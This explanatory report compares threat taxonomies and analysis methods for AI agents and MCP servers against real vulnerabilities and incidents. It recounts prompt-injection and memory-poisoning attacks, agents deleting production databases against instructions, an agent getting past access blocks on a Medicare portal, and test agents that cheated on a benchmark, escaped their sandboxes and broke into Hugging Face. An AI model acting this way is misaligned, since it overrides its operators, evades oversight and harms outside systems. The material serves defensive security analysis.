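Two other counts are close to Microsoft's. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, gives a count of 95 MCP vulnerabilities in 2025. They filtered a large CVE database by keyword and had a language model check the results. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a security vendor's blog post, summarises an analysis by Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee. Kjoelen's total is 99, so it may well be the source of Microsoft's figure.

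The counting rule has less effect on the mix of flaw types. Injection flaws make up over 60% of MCP vulnerabilities in the Trend Micro data, and command injection alone makes up roughly 60% in Kjoelen's. In He and colleagues' dataset, excluding the audio driver leaves 23 vulnerabilities. Command injection and remote code execution account for 11 of these (48%), and adding path traversal raises the share to 70%.

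Reported severity varies far more. Girnus and colleagues report that 38% of MCP vulnerabilities are high or critical, compared with 88% for He and colleagues. Girnus and colleagues appear to count all unscored vulnerabilities as not severe, so the two figures are hard to compare.

A rising total would also be weak evidence that MCP software is getting worse. *Agents on the Patch Path* found that GitHub published between 3,376 and 3,693 reviewed advisories a year from 2023 to 2025, and about three times as many in the first nine months of 2026. When the whole database grows that fast, the number for any one kind of software will probably rise too.

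### Which lists lead to these flaws

The table matches the 23 genuine MCP records to the CWE entries that He and colleagues give for each type and to the nearest heading in OWASP's two top-ten lists. The OWASP matches are a matter of judgement.

| Flaw | Records | CWE entries | Nearest OWASP heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 77, 78 | Unexpected code execution |
| Path traversal | 5 | 22 | Tool misuse and exploitation |
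| Remote code execution | 4 | 94 | Unexpected code execution |
| DNS rebinding (a web page reaches a program on the visitor's own machine) | 2 | 346 | None close |
| Unauthorised access | 2 | 306, 862 | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Password written into the code | 1 | 798 | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Text-matching rule that an attacker can slow down | 1 | 1333 | Unbounded consumption (LLM list) |
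| Attacker's script runs in a web page | 1 | 79 | Improper output handling (LLM list) |

Someone testing mcp-server-git for "unexpected code execution" would have had reason to check every place where the server starts another program. They would probably have tried to make it run a command and could have missed an attack that only overwrites a file. CWE has an entry for this exact mistake, CWE-88, "argument injection". It satisfies the date rule because programmers knew about the mistake long before anyone connected a language model to git.

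Newer lists made for MCP don't necessarily cover ordinary coding errors any better. Microsoft's 2026 taxonomy has a category for MCP and plugin abuse, which covers poisoned tool descriptions and hostile servers that override trusted ones. Its summary of the category doesn't mention command injection or path traversal. SecurityWeek's *Top 25 MCP Vulnerabilities Reveal How AI Agents Can Be Exploited* describes a ranking that includes both command injection and prompt injection.

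The drawback of CWE is its size. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) worked with 399 of its entries in *MCP-in-SoS*, far too many for a tester to check by hand at every point in a system. They used scanning programs instead and found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 public MCP servers (86%).

Scanners raise many false alarms, so an attacker could not necessarily break into 86% of them. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser searched more than 19,000 MCP server repositories with AI and reported that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

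*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) compared CWE directly with an OWASP list. The study covered 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned language-model software and found no new types of coding weakness. The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 cases. But advisories get their CWE labels from an existing catalogue, so a new weakness could easily be filed under the nearest old label.

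Two of the researchers then independently assigned 100 of the advisories to categories from OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, with good agreement (a kappa of 0.76). An advisory could have several categories:

| OWASP category | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
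| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

"Supply chain" ranks first largely because it is broad. Its 44 advisories involve 37 CWE weaknesses, from command injection to missing authentication. For a company that installs someone else's package, any flaw in the package is a supply-chain risk, so the category gives the company a good reason to keep an inventory and install updates. But the package's developer learns almost nothing from the category about which mistake to look for.

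### Old flaws reached through a model

The flaw in mcp-server-git is an old type, but agents give attackers a new way to exploit it. Developers who use git directly type the version names themselves and have little reason to attack their own computers. When an agent uses git, the model supplies the names, and instructions hidden in an email or a stranger's code could make it supply a harmful one.

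A tester who knew CWE but not agents might find this flaw and dismiss it because only the user seems able to supply the name, while one who knew only about prompt injection might check whether the model obeys hidden text and never look at how the git server handles the name. Shifat and colleagues conclude that people need both kinds of list, and this case supports that conclusion. In 10 of their 100 advisories, prompt injection occurred together with improper output handling.

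It is harder to say how often an attack has to go through the model. For *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each one. They judged that 116 were related to language models and that 41 could be exploited only through a model's output or decisions.

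The 41 are 1.4% of the whole collection but 35% of the 116. Models probably make more than 41 flaws easier to reach, because the researchers left out cases with insufficient evidence and their definition excludes flaws that an attacker could reach either through a model or directly.

In 20 of the 41 cases, the model writes code or a formula that other software then runs. For example, an attacker could get an agent built with the Langroid toolkit to put a malicious expression into a calculation on a table of data, and the software would evaluate it. In seven cases the model writes a database query, and in another seven it chooses a tool or fills in the tool's arguments. The last seven involve software that displays or interprets the model's output unsafely.

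These flaws are also harder to repair automatically. Ma and colleagues tried 20 combinations of repair agents and models, and their success rate averaged 10.8% lower than for conventional vulnerabilities. On average, 72% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. One of the models was GPT-5.2-Codex, so current models would probably do better. Still, the result suggests that recognising an old type of flaw doesn't make it easy to block the new route to it without breaking the agent.

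### Design flaws and coding errors

A design flaw is a mistake in the plan, such as giving a service no login, while a coding error is a mistake in carrying out the plan, which may have been sound. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) states that the two occur about equally often, citing an earlier source rather than its own measurements.

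In the MCP data, coding errors seem more common. He et al. attribute seven of the 23 genuine records (30%) to poor access control or gaps in the protocol, the causes closest to a design flaw. For two of those seven, they also cite poor input checking.

Whether a vulnerability is an ordinary coding error can be disputed. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* traces a family of vulnerabilities to one decision in Anthropic's development kits, which start a local MCP server by running whatever command is in the server's configuration. If an application lets strangers edit that configuration, they can run commands on the application's machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic declined to change this behaviour and called it "expected".

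OX Security puts two of the 24 vulnerabilities in this family, and He and colleagues blame both on poor input checking. Either reading is defensible, because the applications could have checked the command, and a more restrictive kit would have made the check unnecessary. One of the two is already among the seven design flaws, so adopting OX Security's view would add the other and bring the total to eight.

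A broader definition of design would raise it much further. Santos and colleagues, in their work on architectural security tactics, treat input checking as a decision that shapes the whole system. If an MCP server checks everything a model sends in one place, a programmer who adds a new tool doesn't have to remember to add a check. On this view, many of the 18 input failures began with a design that left checking to each programmer. Design reviewers could recommend a common check without predicting any particular bug.

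### Different techniques find different flaws

Research on ordinary software suggests that a single method is unlikely to find most of the flaws. In 2011 Austin and Williams compared several methods of searching finished software for vulnerabilities and found that the methods detected largely different ones. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison of four methods on an open-source medical records system: automatic scans of the code, automatic attacks on the running program, planned manual tests, and exploratory manual tests.

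The code scans found the most vulnerabilities, but free exploration found more of the severe ones, so a company that chose its method by the number of flaws found would have picked the wrong one for preventing serious harm. Neither study tested threat modelling, but a design review would probably complement these techniques rather than replace any of them.

A design review can also help decide where to use the other techniques. Theisen and colleagues estimated the attack surface of Windows from crash reports, reasoning that users' input can reach any code that appears in a crash. The code that appeared in crashes contained a disproportionate share of the known vulnerabilities, so a reviewer who started there would have saved time. The OpenClaw advisories are similarly concentrated, with most of them in four of ten attack surfaces.

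This may work less well for agents. In the office assistant, the model that reads the email also supplies the arguments for the file search, the database and the shell. Text from a stranger could reach any of them, so nearly every tool is on the attack surface and the measure doesn't much narrow down where to look. The company would have to rank the tools some other way, perhaps by how much damage each could do.

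### Damage from bugs that nobody named

A design review before any code was written could reasonably have caught several of the 23 flaws. One MCP development kit left its protection against DNS rebinding off by default, and a desktop program called Dive added new MCP servers from web links without properly asking the user. Both flaws are visible in a description of how the software is meant to work.

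The review would have been much less likely to catch a second flaw in mcp-server-git. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail*, users could restrict the server to one repository (a project's folder of code), but the server never checked that later requests stayed inside it. An analyst reviewing the design would have seen the restriction and marked it as in place. Finding the flaw required someone to read the code or ask the server for a different repository.

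Threat modelling can still help, because analysts can limit the damage from a bug without knowing that it exists. For example, if they assume that any tool might misbehave and give the git server an account that can write to only one folder, neither flaw lets an attacker overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. An analyst using STPA could derive a similar limit from the rule that comparing two versions must never change a file.

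Isolation has limits. OX Security accepts that sandboxing commands keeps attackers away from other users' data, but notes that they could still steal computing power or use the machine to disguise their traffic. The git server also must be able to change the developer's code, so an attacker who controls it could damage that code however well the company isolates the rest of the computer.

The reply is also weak evidence about which taxonomy is best. Giving software only the permissions it needs is standard security advice, and a company could follow it after reading almost any of the lists, or none of them. The git server's restricted account could therefore contain a later attack even if the taxonomy hadn't helped anyone anticipate it.

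Restricted permissions matter even more when there is no coding error to fix. According to the blog post about Kjoelen's analysis, many of the largest MCP breaches, including ones at GitHub and Atlassian, involved systems that worked as designed. The vendor sells MCP monitoring tools, so it has an interest in this view. The argument is still plausible, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction and uses permissions its owner gave it may not have a flaw that anyone would record as a CVE.

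## Predictions of 2025 checked against later events

A dated taxonomy is a forecast of the kinds of failure, though it cannot name specific errors in code that does not yet exist. OpenClaw's February and April advisories provided a test only of a list that researchers had sorted from earlier flaws. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures is a better test case because the company published it in April 2025, before the EchoLeak disclosure, the Replit deletion and the release of OpenClaw. Microsoft revised it in June 2026 after a year of attacking deployed agents.

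### The 27 failure modes of April 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, developed the taxonomy. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) describes how the team interviewed outside developers of agents, consulted teams across Microsoft, and applied failure mode and effects analysis to current agents and to those it expected to see. The team identified 27 failure modes: 16 security failures, which compromise the system's data or operation, and 11 safety failures, which typically harm users or society.

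| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | An attacker takes over an agent, adds a hostile one, impersonates one, tampers with the way new ones are set up, redirects the flow of work, or assembles a jailbreak across several agents | Agents pass harmful text to each other, favour some users over others, put their objective ahead of people's safety, or leave an organisation unable to do its own work |
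| Already known, but worse in agents | Prompt injection through outside content, memory poisoning, poisoned knowledge bases, bypassed human approval, compromised tools, incorrect permissions, exhausted resources, poor isolation, excessive agency, lost data provenance | Hallucination, misread instructions, amplified bias, unhealthy attachment, agents posing as people, uninformed consent, poor accountability |

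An unranked list of 27 dangers is a weak forecast, because a company can't test for all of them at once. Pete Bryan and colleagues did single out prompt injection through outside content as potentially the most significant. Bryan also named four "more immediate challenges" to a reporter for *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), which are much easier to check: agent compromise, prompt injection through outside content, bypassed human approval and memory poisoning.

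Microsoft based its list partly on its own red teaming, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), so the entries were not pure predictions. In a memory poisoning experiment described in the white paper, researchers sent an email assistant a message that planted a false standing instruction in its memory to forward correspondence about the company's code to an outsider. They then sent ten ordinary emails about code, and the assistant forwarded four. It had not checked its memory before replying to the other six. When the researchers changed its instructions to encourage checking, it forwarded more than 80%. Ten emails are a small sample, but the team already knew from its own work that the attack was possible when it put memory poisoning on the list.

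### What a year of red teaming found

Microsoft reports that bypassed human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently. These attacks generally succeed because people get too little chance to judge what they are approving. Memory poisoning and prompt injection through outside content were also frequent. Testers often combined the two, since one successful injection can plant an instruction in memory that affects later sessions.

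These are three of Bryan's four picks. Somebody who chose four of the 27 failure modes at random would have had almost no chance of including all three:

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{27}{3}} = \frac{4}{2925} \approx 0.14\%$$

So the predictions were not lucky guesses, but the team that made them also ran the tests, and testers who expect prompt injection to work will presumably try it early and often. The fourth prediction, agent compromise, is so broad that almost any successful injection could count as an example.

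All three frequent failures come from the "already known" half of the list. None of the six security failures that Bryan and colleagues considered new with agents appears among the patterns Microsoft describes. Those six mainly concern systems with several agents, and Microsoft doesn't say how many of these it tested, so their absence may reflect the choice of systems more than the level of danger.

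Red teaming also shows only what a skilled attacker can do. In the earlier formula for recorded injections, $R = N \times a \times s \times q$, a red team sets $a$ to 1 by making the attempt itself, so it learns something about $s$, the chance of success, but nothing about how often strangers try. The findings agree with the OWASP vote, which ranked prompt injection first, but not with the incident records, where it was outside the top ten. This is unsurprising because the voters and the testers do similar work.

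Microsoft writes that its testing "confirmed some predictions, falsified others", but its announcement doesn't name the falsified ones, and they are hard to guess. Failed attacks can't refute a taxonomy entry that states no likelihood, because the next attack might succeed. Some claims in the taxonomy's first version were easier to refute, such as those about the kinds of system in which each new failure was likely to occur. Knowing which predictions failed would be very useful to a company deciding which tests to drop.

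### Seven additions

The revision has seven new categories. The last two columns are a judgement about how each relates to the first version.

| Addition | Plain definition | Nearest entry in 2025 | Reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | Prompt injection through outside content | New technology |
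| MCP and plugin abuse | A hostile server exploits the trust that agents place in tools and their descriptions | Compromised tools | New technology |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task quietly replace the agent's goal | Agent compromise | Finer distinction |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims an identity or rights it doesn't have, and a coordinating agent believes it | Agent impersonation | Finer distinction |
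| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | Memory poisoning | Finer distinction |
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component brings in harmful instructions written in ordinary language | Compromised tools | Omission |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan | None | Omission |

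The newness of the technology only partly explains what the predictions missed. MCP and agents that operate user interfaces both existed in April 2025. MCP dates from 2024, and Bryan and colleagues recommended limiting which parts of a user interface an agent could touch. But few of the people they interviewed may have been using these technologies yet, and a forecast based on interviews tends to describe what the interviewees are already building.

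The supply chain entry is the most debatable. Microsoft calls it a new failure because nobody could attack an agent through a tool's description until agents began reading descriptions from public registries. But OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications was already out, with supply chain in third place and system prompt leakage, which is close to capability disclosure, in seventh. Bryan and colleagues had excluded failures that agents inherit from their models unless the agent added something. Leaked instructions qualify for the exception because an agent that reveals them also tells an attacker which tools it has, whereas a chatbot that reveals them mostly embarrasses its owner. In many of the most damaging attacks in Microsoft's tests, the attacker first had to get this information, and could often do so just by asking.

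Six of the seven additions closely match categories in the first version, so an analyst could have classified the corresponding attacks under those categories and reported 86% coverage. But a tester using the 2025 wording would have been unlikely to try putting tiny text in a screenshot. Microsoft evidently agreed, since it now tells companies to require tests for visual attacks, goal hijacking, session contamination and capability disclosure in agents that handle live data.

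Three of the additions also resemble agent goal hijack, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities and insecure inter-agent communication, which are headings on the agentic list OWASP published six months before the revision. Microsoft's red team helped to shape that list, according to the company's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. MITRE ATLAS is also connected to Microsoft, because it grew out of a catalogue that Microsoft and MITRE produced with 11 other organisations in 2020. Agreement among these lists is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independently developed lists would be.

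### Deletions described in advance

All seven additions are attacks or help an attacker, because they came from red teaming, which rarely reveals what an agent does when no one is attacking it. The first version covered such behavior better, and two of its short scenarios are among the clearest cases of foresight in any of the taxonomies.

In the first scenario, an agent adding entries to a database notices that storage is running out and deletes all the existing entries to make room. In the second, a user discussing a single record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Bryan and colleagues published both about three months before the Replit deletion, so they satisfy the date rule, and they would have given a tester a good reason to check whether a coding agent could delete live data. Neither quite matches the Replit incident, in which the agent deleted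 data despite repeated instructions to change nothing.

The scenarios anticipate later events, but the categories do little to help readers find them. The storage scenario appears under "Prioritization leading to user safety issues", alongside one in which a laboratory agent exposes people to a harmful substance. A database administrator with limited time would probably not read that entry.

The same list has a category for excessive agency, in which an agent goes beyond what anyone expects of it. In its scenario, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent dismisses the employee. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* uses a category of that name for the Replit deletion. Cisco's updated framework also covers agents that cheat on the checks meant to verify their work. It discusses events of July 2026, so it cannot have predicted the Replit deletion, only classified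 it afterwards. Cisco did, however, use recorded accidents to extend its list, whereas Microsoft's revision relied on staged attacks.

### Developers, researchers and recorded harm

Microsoft's forecast came from one team, whereas Rao and colleagues compared the concerns of two much larger groups, developers and researchers, with recorded harm. For developers, they started with 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, of which 64,116 had a section on risk. About 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template's request for details unanswered. The rest yielded 37,401 mentions of risks. For researchers, they used the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects entries from 43 published frameworks. The recorded harms were the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

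GPT-4o extracted the risks from the cards and sorted them into seven categories. It classified each risk three times, and Rao and colleagues kept a category for a risk only if it came up at least twice. They treated the incidents the same way but used the existing human labels for the MIT repository. The table combines the two largest categories, and the researchers' 40% for that combination is 100% minus the shares of the other five.

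| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxicity and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers over-predicted the faults they could see while building a model and under-predicted nearly all the risks that depend on how people use it. Researchers over-predicted slow social harms and under-predicted misinformation by about half. Both groups gave too little attention to malicious use, though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents.

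Part of the researchers' shortfall may come from the labelling. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT repository, it put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that human coders had placed elsewhere, or about three percentage points each. If it labelled the incidents the same way, it exaggerated the researchers' gap in these two categories. The gap is seven points for misinformation and five for malicious use. Rao and colleagues point out that many of the disputed labels were defensible, because the categories overlap.

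The shares in the developers' column could reflect which texts developers copied as much as what they thought, because 96% of the cards' risk sections were exact duplicates and the comparison counts repeated mentions. Rao and colleagues give the same 44% and 37% for the two largest categories after removing duplicates, so either the copying made little difference or they used one set of figures for both counts.

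Many entries were also too vague to be useful. One card listed "makes mistakes", which covers almost any failure. Another, for a video model, listed "outputs realistic faces". An analyst could match that entry to a deepfake fraud afterwards, but it doesn't mention fraud or indicate likely victims.

These results transfer poorly to agents, because most of the incidents predate them. The incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and an image search whose first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. In the privacy and security category, attacks on AI systems and leaks of private information each received 6% of researchers' attention, but attacks made up 1% of incidents and leaks 7%. The low share of attacks does not show that researchers worry too much about them, because an attacker who deceives an AI office assistant can reach the customer database, while deceiving a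 chatbot produces only a bad answer.

Rao and colleagues could still test foresight by comparing later incidents with the model cards that existed in October 2022, which they also have. Malicious use made up only about 1% of the risks at that time. The sample would be small, at 322 cards with distinct risk sections, but their developers could not have been describing the incidents of 2023 and 2024.

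### A confirmed incident for nearly every category

In June 2026, six months after publishing its list of ten risk categories for agentic AI, OWASP said that nearly every category had at least one confirmed incident.

One incident per category is enough to make the claim true, and that is a low bar. Suppose that 100 incidents become public after a list appears, and that its rarest category fits just 3% of all incidents. The chance that this category has at least one is

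$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{100} \approx 0.95$$

Because one incident can fit several categories, even fewer incidents are needed to cover the list. At the Agent Incident Registry's average of 2.14 codes per record, five well-chosen incidents could cover all ten categories. To judge the list, a reader would need the number of incidents in each category, with those that fit several categories marked, and the evidence for each incident, since "confirmed" could include a flaw with no known victim, such as EchoLeak.

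Then there is the date rule. Both EchoLeak and the Replit deletion were well known by the time OWASP published the list in December 2025. They can illustrate agent goal hijack and tool misuse but earn the list no credit for foresight. For seven of the ten categories, there is other evidence to consider:

| OWASP category | Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | A coding agent destroyed DataTalks.Club's production database in February 2026 | Realised harm |
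| Identity and privilege abuse | An agent at PocketOS used a token it had found to delete a database in April 2026 | Realised harm |
| Supply chain | Malicious plugins, some of which stole passwords, appeared in OpenClaw's marketplace in early 2026 | Attacks in the wild |
| Rogue agents | Models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 | Realised harm |
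| Unexpected code execution | OpenClaw's maintainers published dozens of advisories about its command policy in 2026 | Vulnerability disclosures |
| Memory poisoning | Microsoft's testers did it often | Tests, some possibly before December 2025 |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Microsoft added a category for false claims of authority between agents | Tests, some possibly before December 2025 |

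The first five rows support OWASP's predictions, though some fit loosely. For example, nobody abused the PocketOS agent's identity, because the agent picked up the token itself. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because a red team can produce an example of almost any category it sets out to test. Later incidents may well match goal hijack, cascading failures and misplaced human trust too, but each would need the same check.

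The supply chain category has the best claim to have anticipated later events. OWASP published it a few weeks before OpenClaw became popular, and it correctly directs testers to the add-ons and whoever controls them. Operators of software marketplaces had dealt with malicious uploads for years, so they hardly needed a new list to expect them. Microsoft nevertheless cites a count of 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace soon after its launch, which suggests that nobody was checking uploads carefully.

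## Six incidents scored under all three approaches

OWASP's supply chain category pointed testers towards malicious plugins before OpenClaw became popular, but testers using MAESTRO or STPA might have checked for them too. To compare the approaches, we have to apply all three to the same incidents, using only what was available before each incident happened. The six incidents below run from June 2025 to July 2026.

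### How the scoring works

An approach scores "named" if its published questions or entries would have led a tester to the specific action or connection that failed. It scores "broad" if the only category that fits would also fit many unrelated failures, and "missed" if its questions would have led the tester elsewhere. The scores are this reference's own judgements.

The architecture-based tools are STRIDE, which long predates the incidents, and MAESTRO, from February 2025. For the two 2025 incidents, the threat-based tool is OWASP's *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, a list of 15 threats published in February 2025. For the four 2026 incidents, it is OWASP's Top 10 for agents, from December 2025. The two threat models written for OpenClaw itself in February 2026 don't count because its maintainers had already fixed the flaw scored here.

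The hazard-based approach is harder to score because STPA is a set of questions, and hardly anyone had published answers for AI agents before these incidents. An analyst who already knows what happened can use STPA to derive almost any outcome. To limit this, the approach gets credit only for losses the system's owner could be expected to list and commands that would appear in an ordinary description of the system. The hypothetical analyst always works for the organisation that built or ran the agent or, for the plugins, the marketplace.

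### EchoLeak and the Replit deletion

In EchoLeak, the June 2025 demonstration, instructions hidden in an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data while answering its user's question. The tool misuse entry in OWASP's February 2025 list includes agents that take in manipulated data and then act in unintended ways. That entry would have given a tester good reason to send Copilot a manipulated email, so the score is "named".

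STRIDE would have led an analyst to examine the right path, from outside senders through the mailbox to Copilot, and to ask about tampering and information disclosure. But tampering usually means altering someone else's data, and this attacker altered nothing. MAESTRO's layers don't include prompt injection by name either, so the architecture-based score is "broad".

An analyst using STPA would have listed the leak of confidential data as a loss, then looked for commands that could send data out. Copilot gave no such command because it only answered a question. The analyst could have treated "show the user an answer" as a command with its own dangers, but that is easy to overlook, so STPA's score is also "broad".

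STPA does very well on the Replit agent's deletion of a production database during a code freeze in July 2025. An analyst would identify the loss (customers' data), the command ("delete") and the way the command is unsafe (given when it should not be) almost at the start.

Architecture-based analysis misses the deletion, because the agent used a connection and rights it was supposed to have, and no attacker had manipulated it. OWASP's February 2025 list has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour, which covers agents that take forbidden actions to reach a goal. The deletion fits, but so would an agent that lies to a customer, and a tester who read the entry would not necessarily have thought of databases, so the match is scored "broad". Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy has a closer match, a scenario in which an agent deletes a whole table, but the taxonomy is not scored here because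 it mixes several approaches.

### A stolen token and a marketplace full of malware

CVE-2026-25253 is a flaw in the web page where OpenClaw users control their agent. The page accepted the address of a gateway (the hub that connects OpenClaw's parts) from a web link, connected to that address without asking, and sent it the user's access token. An attacker who persuaded a user to open a crafted link could receive the token and use it to take over the agent, which could run commands on the user's computer. The maintainers fixed the flaw at the end of January 2026. The CVE record does not show whether anyone was harmed.

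STRIDE suits this kind of flaw best. The connection from the control page to the gateway crosses a trust boundary and carries a secret, so the analyst would ask whether something could pose as the gateway and whether the connection could disclose the secret. Either question leads to the flaw. The same questions would also have led to a similar weakness in OpenClaw's tools, part of the three-flaw chain that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed.

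OWASP's Top 10 and STPA both score "broad" here. The closest OWASP heading is identity and privilege abuse. A stolen token belongs there, but a tester who started from that heading would more likely have checked what the agent's accounts could reach than how a web page chose its gateway. With STPA, an analyst would have asked whether OpenClaw might obey a command from a stranger. That is the right question, but the answer depends on how the parts connect, which a list of commands doesn't show.

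The malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace are the easiest of the six incidents to anticipate, and all three approaches score "named", so this incident can't help to rank them. OWASP, in its supply chain entry, tells testers to check add-ons and whoever controls them. MAESTRO includes marketplaces in its seventh layer and malicious software components in its third. In STPA, one of the four standard forms of unsafe action is a command that comes too early, which covers a marketplace's "publish" command when it is given before anyone has examined the plugin.

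### The Medicare statistics portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs this incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards on the company's public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, so it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia.

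There the agent made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. According to reports summarised in the AI Incident Database, the agent got past repeated access blocks. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that some of the files it accessed were not public. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information.

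OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor.

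An analyst at OpenAI who applied STPA to a research agent would have started with its main command, requesting information from a website. A command can be unsafe if it goes on for too long, and an agent that keeps trying to get into a site that has refused it is a fairly direct example. The score is "named", with some doubt, because it depends on the analyst having listed damage to an outsider's systems as a loss. Someone analysing a tool for research on medical spending might have thought only of wrong answers.

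The architecture-based tools miss the breach because an analyst using STRIDE or MAESTRO looks for threats against the system in the diagram, and here that system did the damage. For an analyst at Services Australia, asking about elevation of privilege where the portal passed public input to a server would have led directly to the flaw. Scoring from the victim's side would change this "missed" to "named".

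OWASP's Top 10 includes "Rogue agents", which covers agents that act harmfully outside their authority. The description fits the breach, but it would fit any other unauthorised harm just as well, so the score is "broad".

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion into part of its production systems that autonomous AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company published the disclosure before it knew who was responsible. The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processed it, and then reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

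OpenAI established on 20 July that the agents were its own and announced this the next day. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran each one in a sandbox that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the sandboxes could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

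The trouble started well before the breach:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes Artifactory offline and starts repairs |
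| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave notes and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate and block the test |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation group METR, counts about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

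Nobody had told them to attack anyone. They wanted the answers to the test, and they guessed that Hugging Face might host them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

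$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47 \text{ times as likely}$$

Most agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

An architecture-based analysis could have found the route out of the sandboxes. A data-flow diagram would show an arrow from every "isolated" sandbox to Artifactory, and another from Artifactory to the internet. The analyst would then ask what happens if a sandbox writes to Artifactory or gains administrator rights there, which covers both the message board and the escape. The score is "named", but it is again doubtful, because OpenAI set up this arrangement deliberately so that agents could install software, and considered the controls adequate for the threat as it then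 understood it. The diagram would have shown a connection the company already knew about, and the company would still have had to decide that the connection was dangerous.

OWASP's Top 10 scores "broad" here because its "Rogue agents" heading fits only loosely, as it does for the Medicare breach. "Insecure inter-agent communication" doesn't fit because it covers forged or altered messages between agents that are supposed to communicate, and these agents were not supposed to communicate at all.

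Hugging Face wrote that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that people in the industry had been forecasting. That was reasonable from its position, but for OpenAI the same event was a failure with no attacker. A company that prepared for an agentic attacker would have strengthened its own defences and had no reason to consider how its own tests might affect others.

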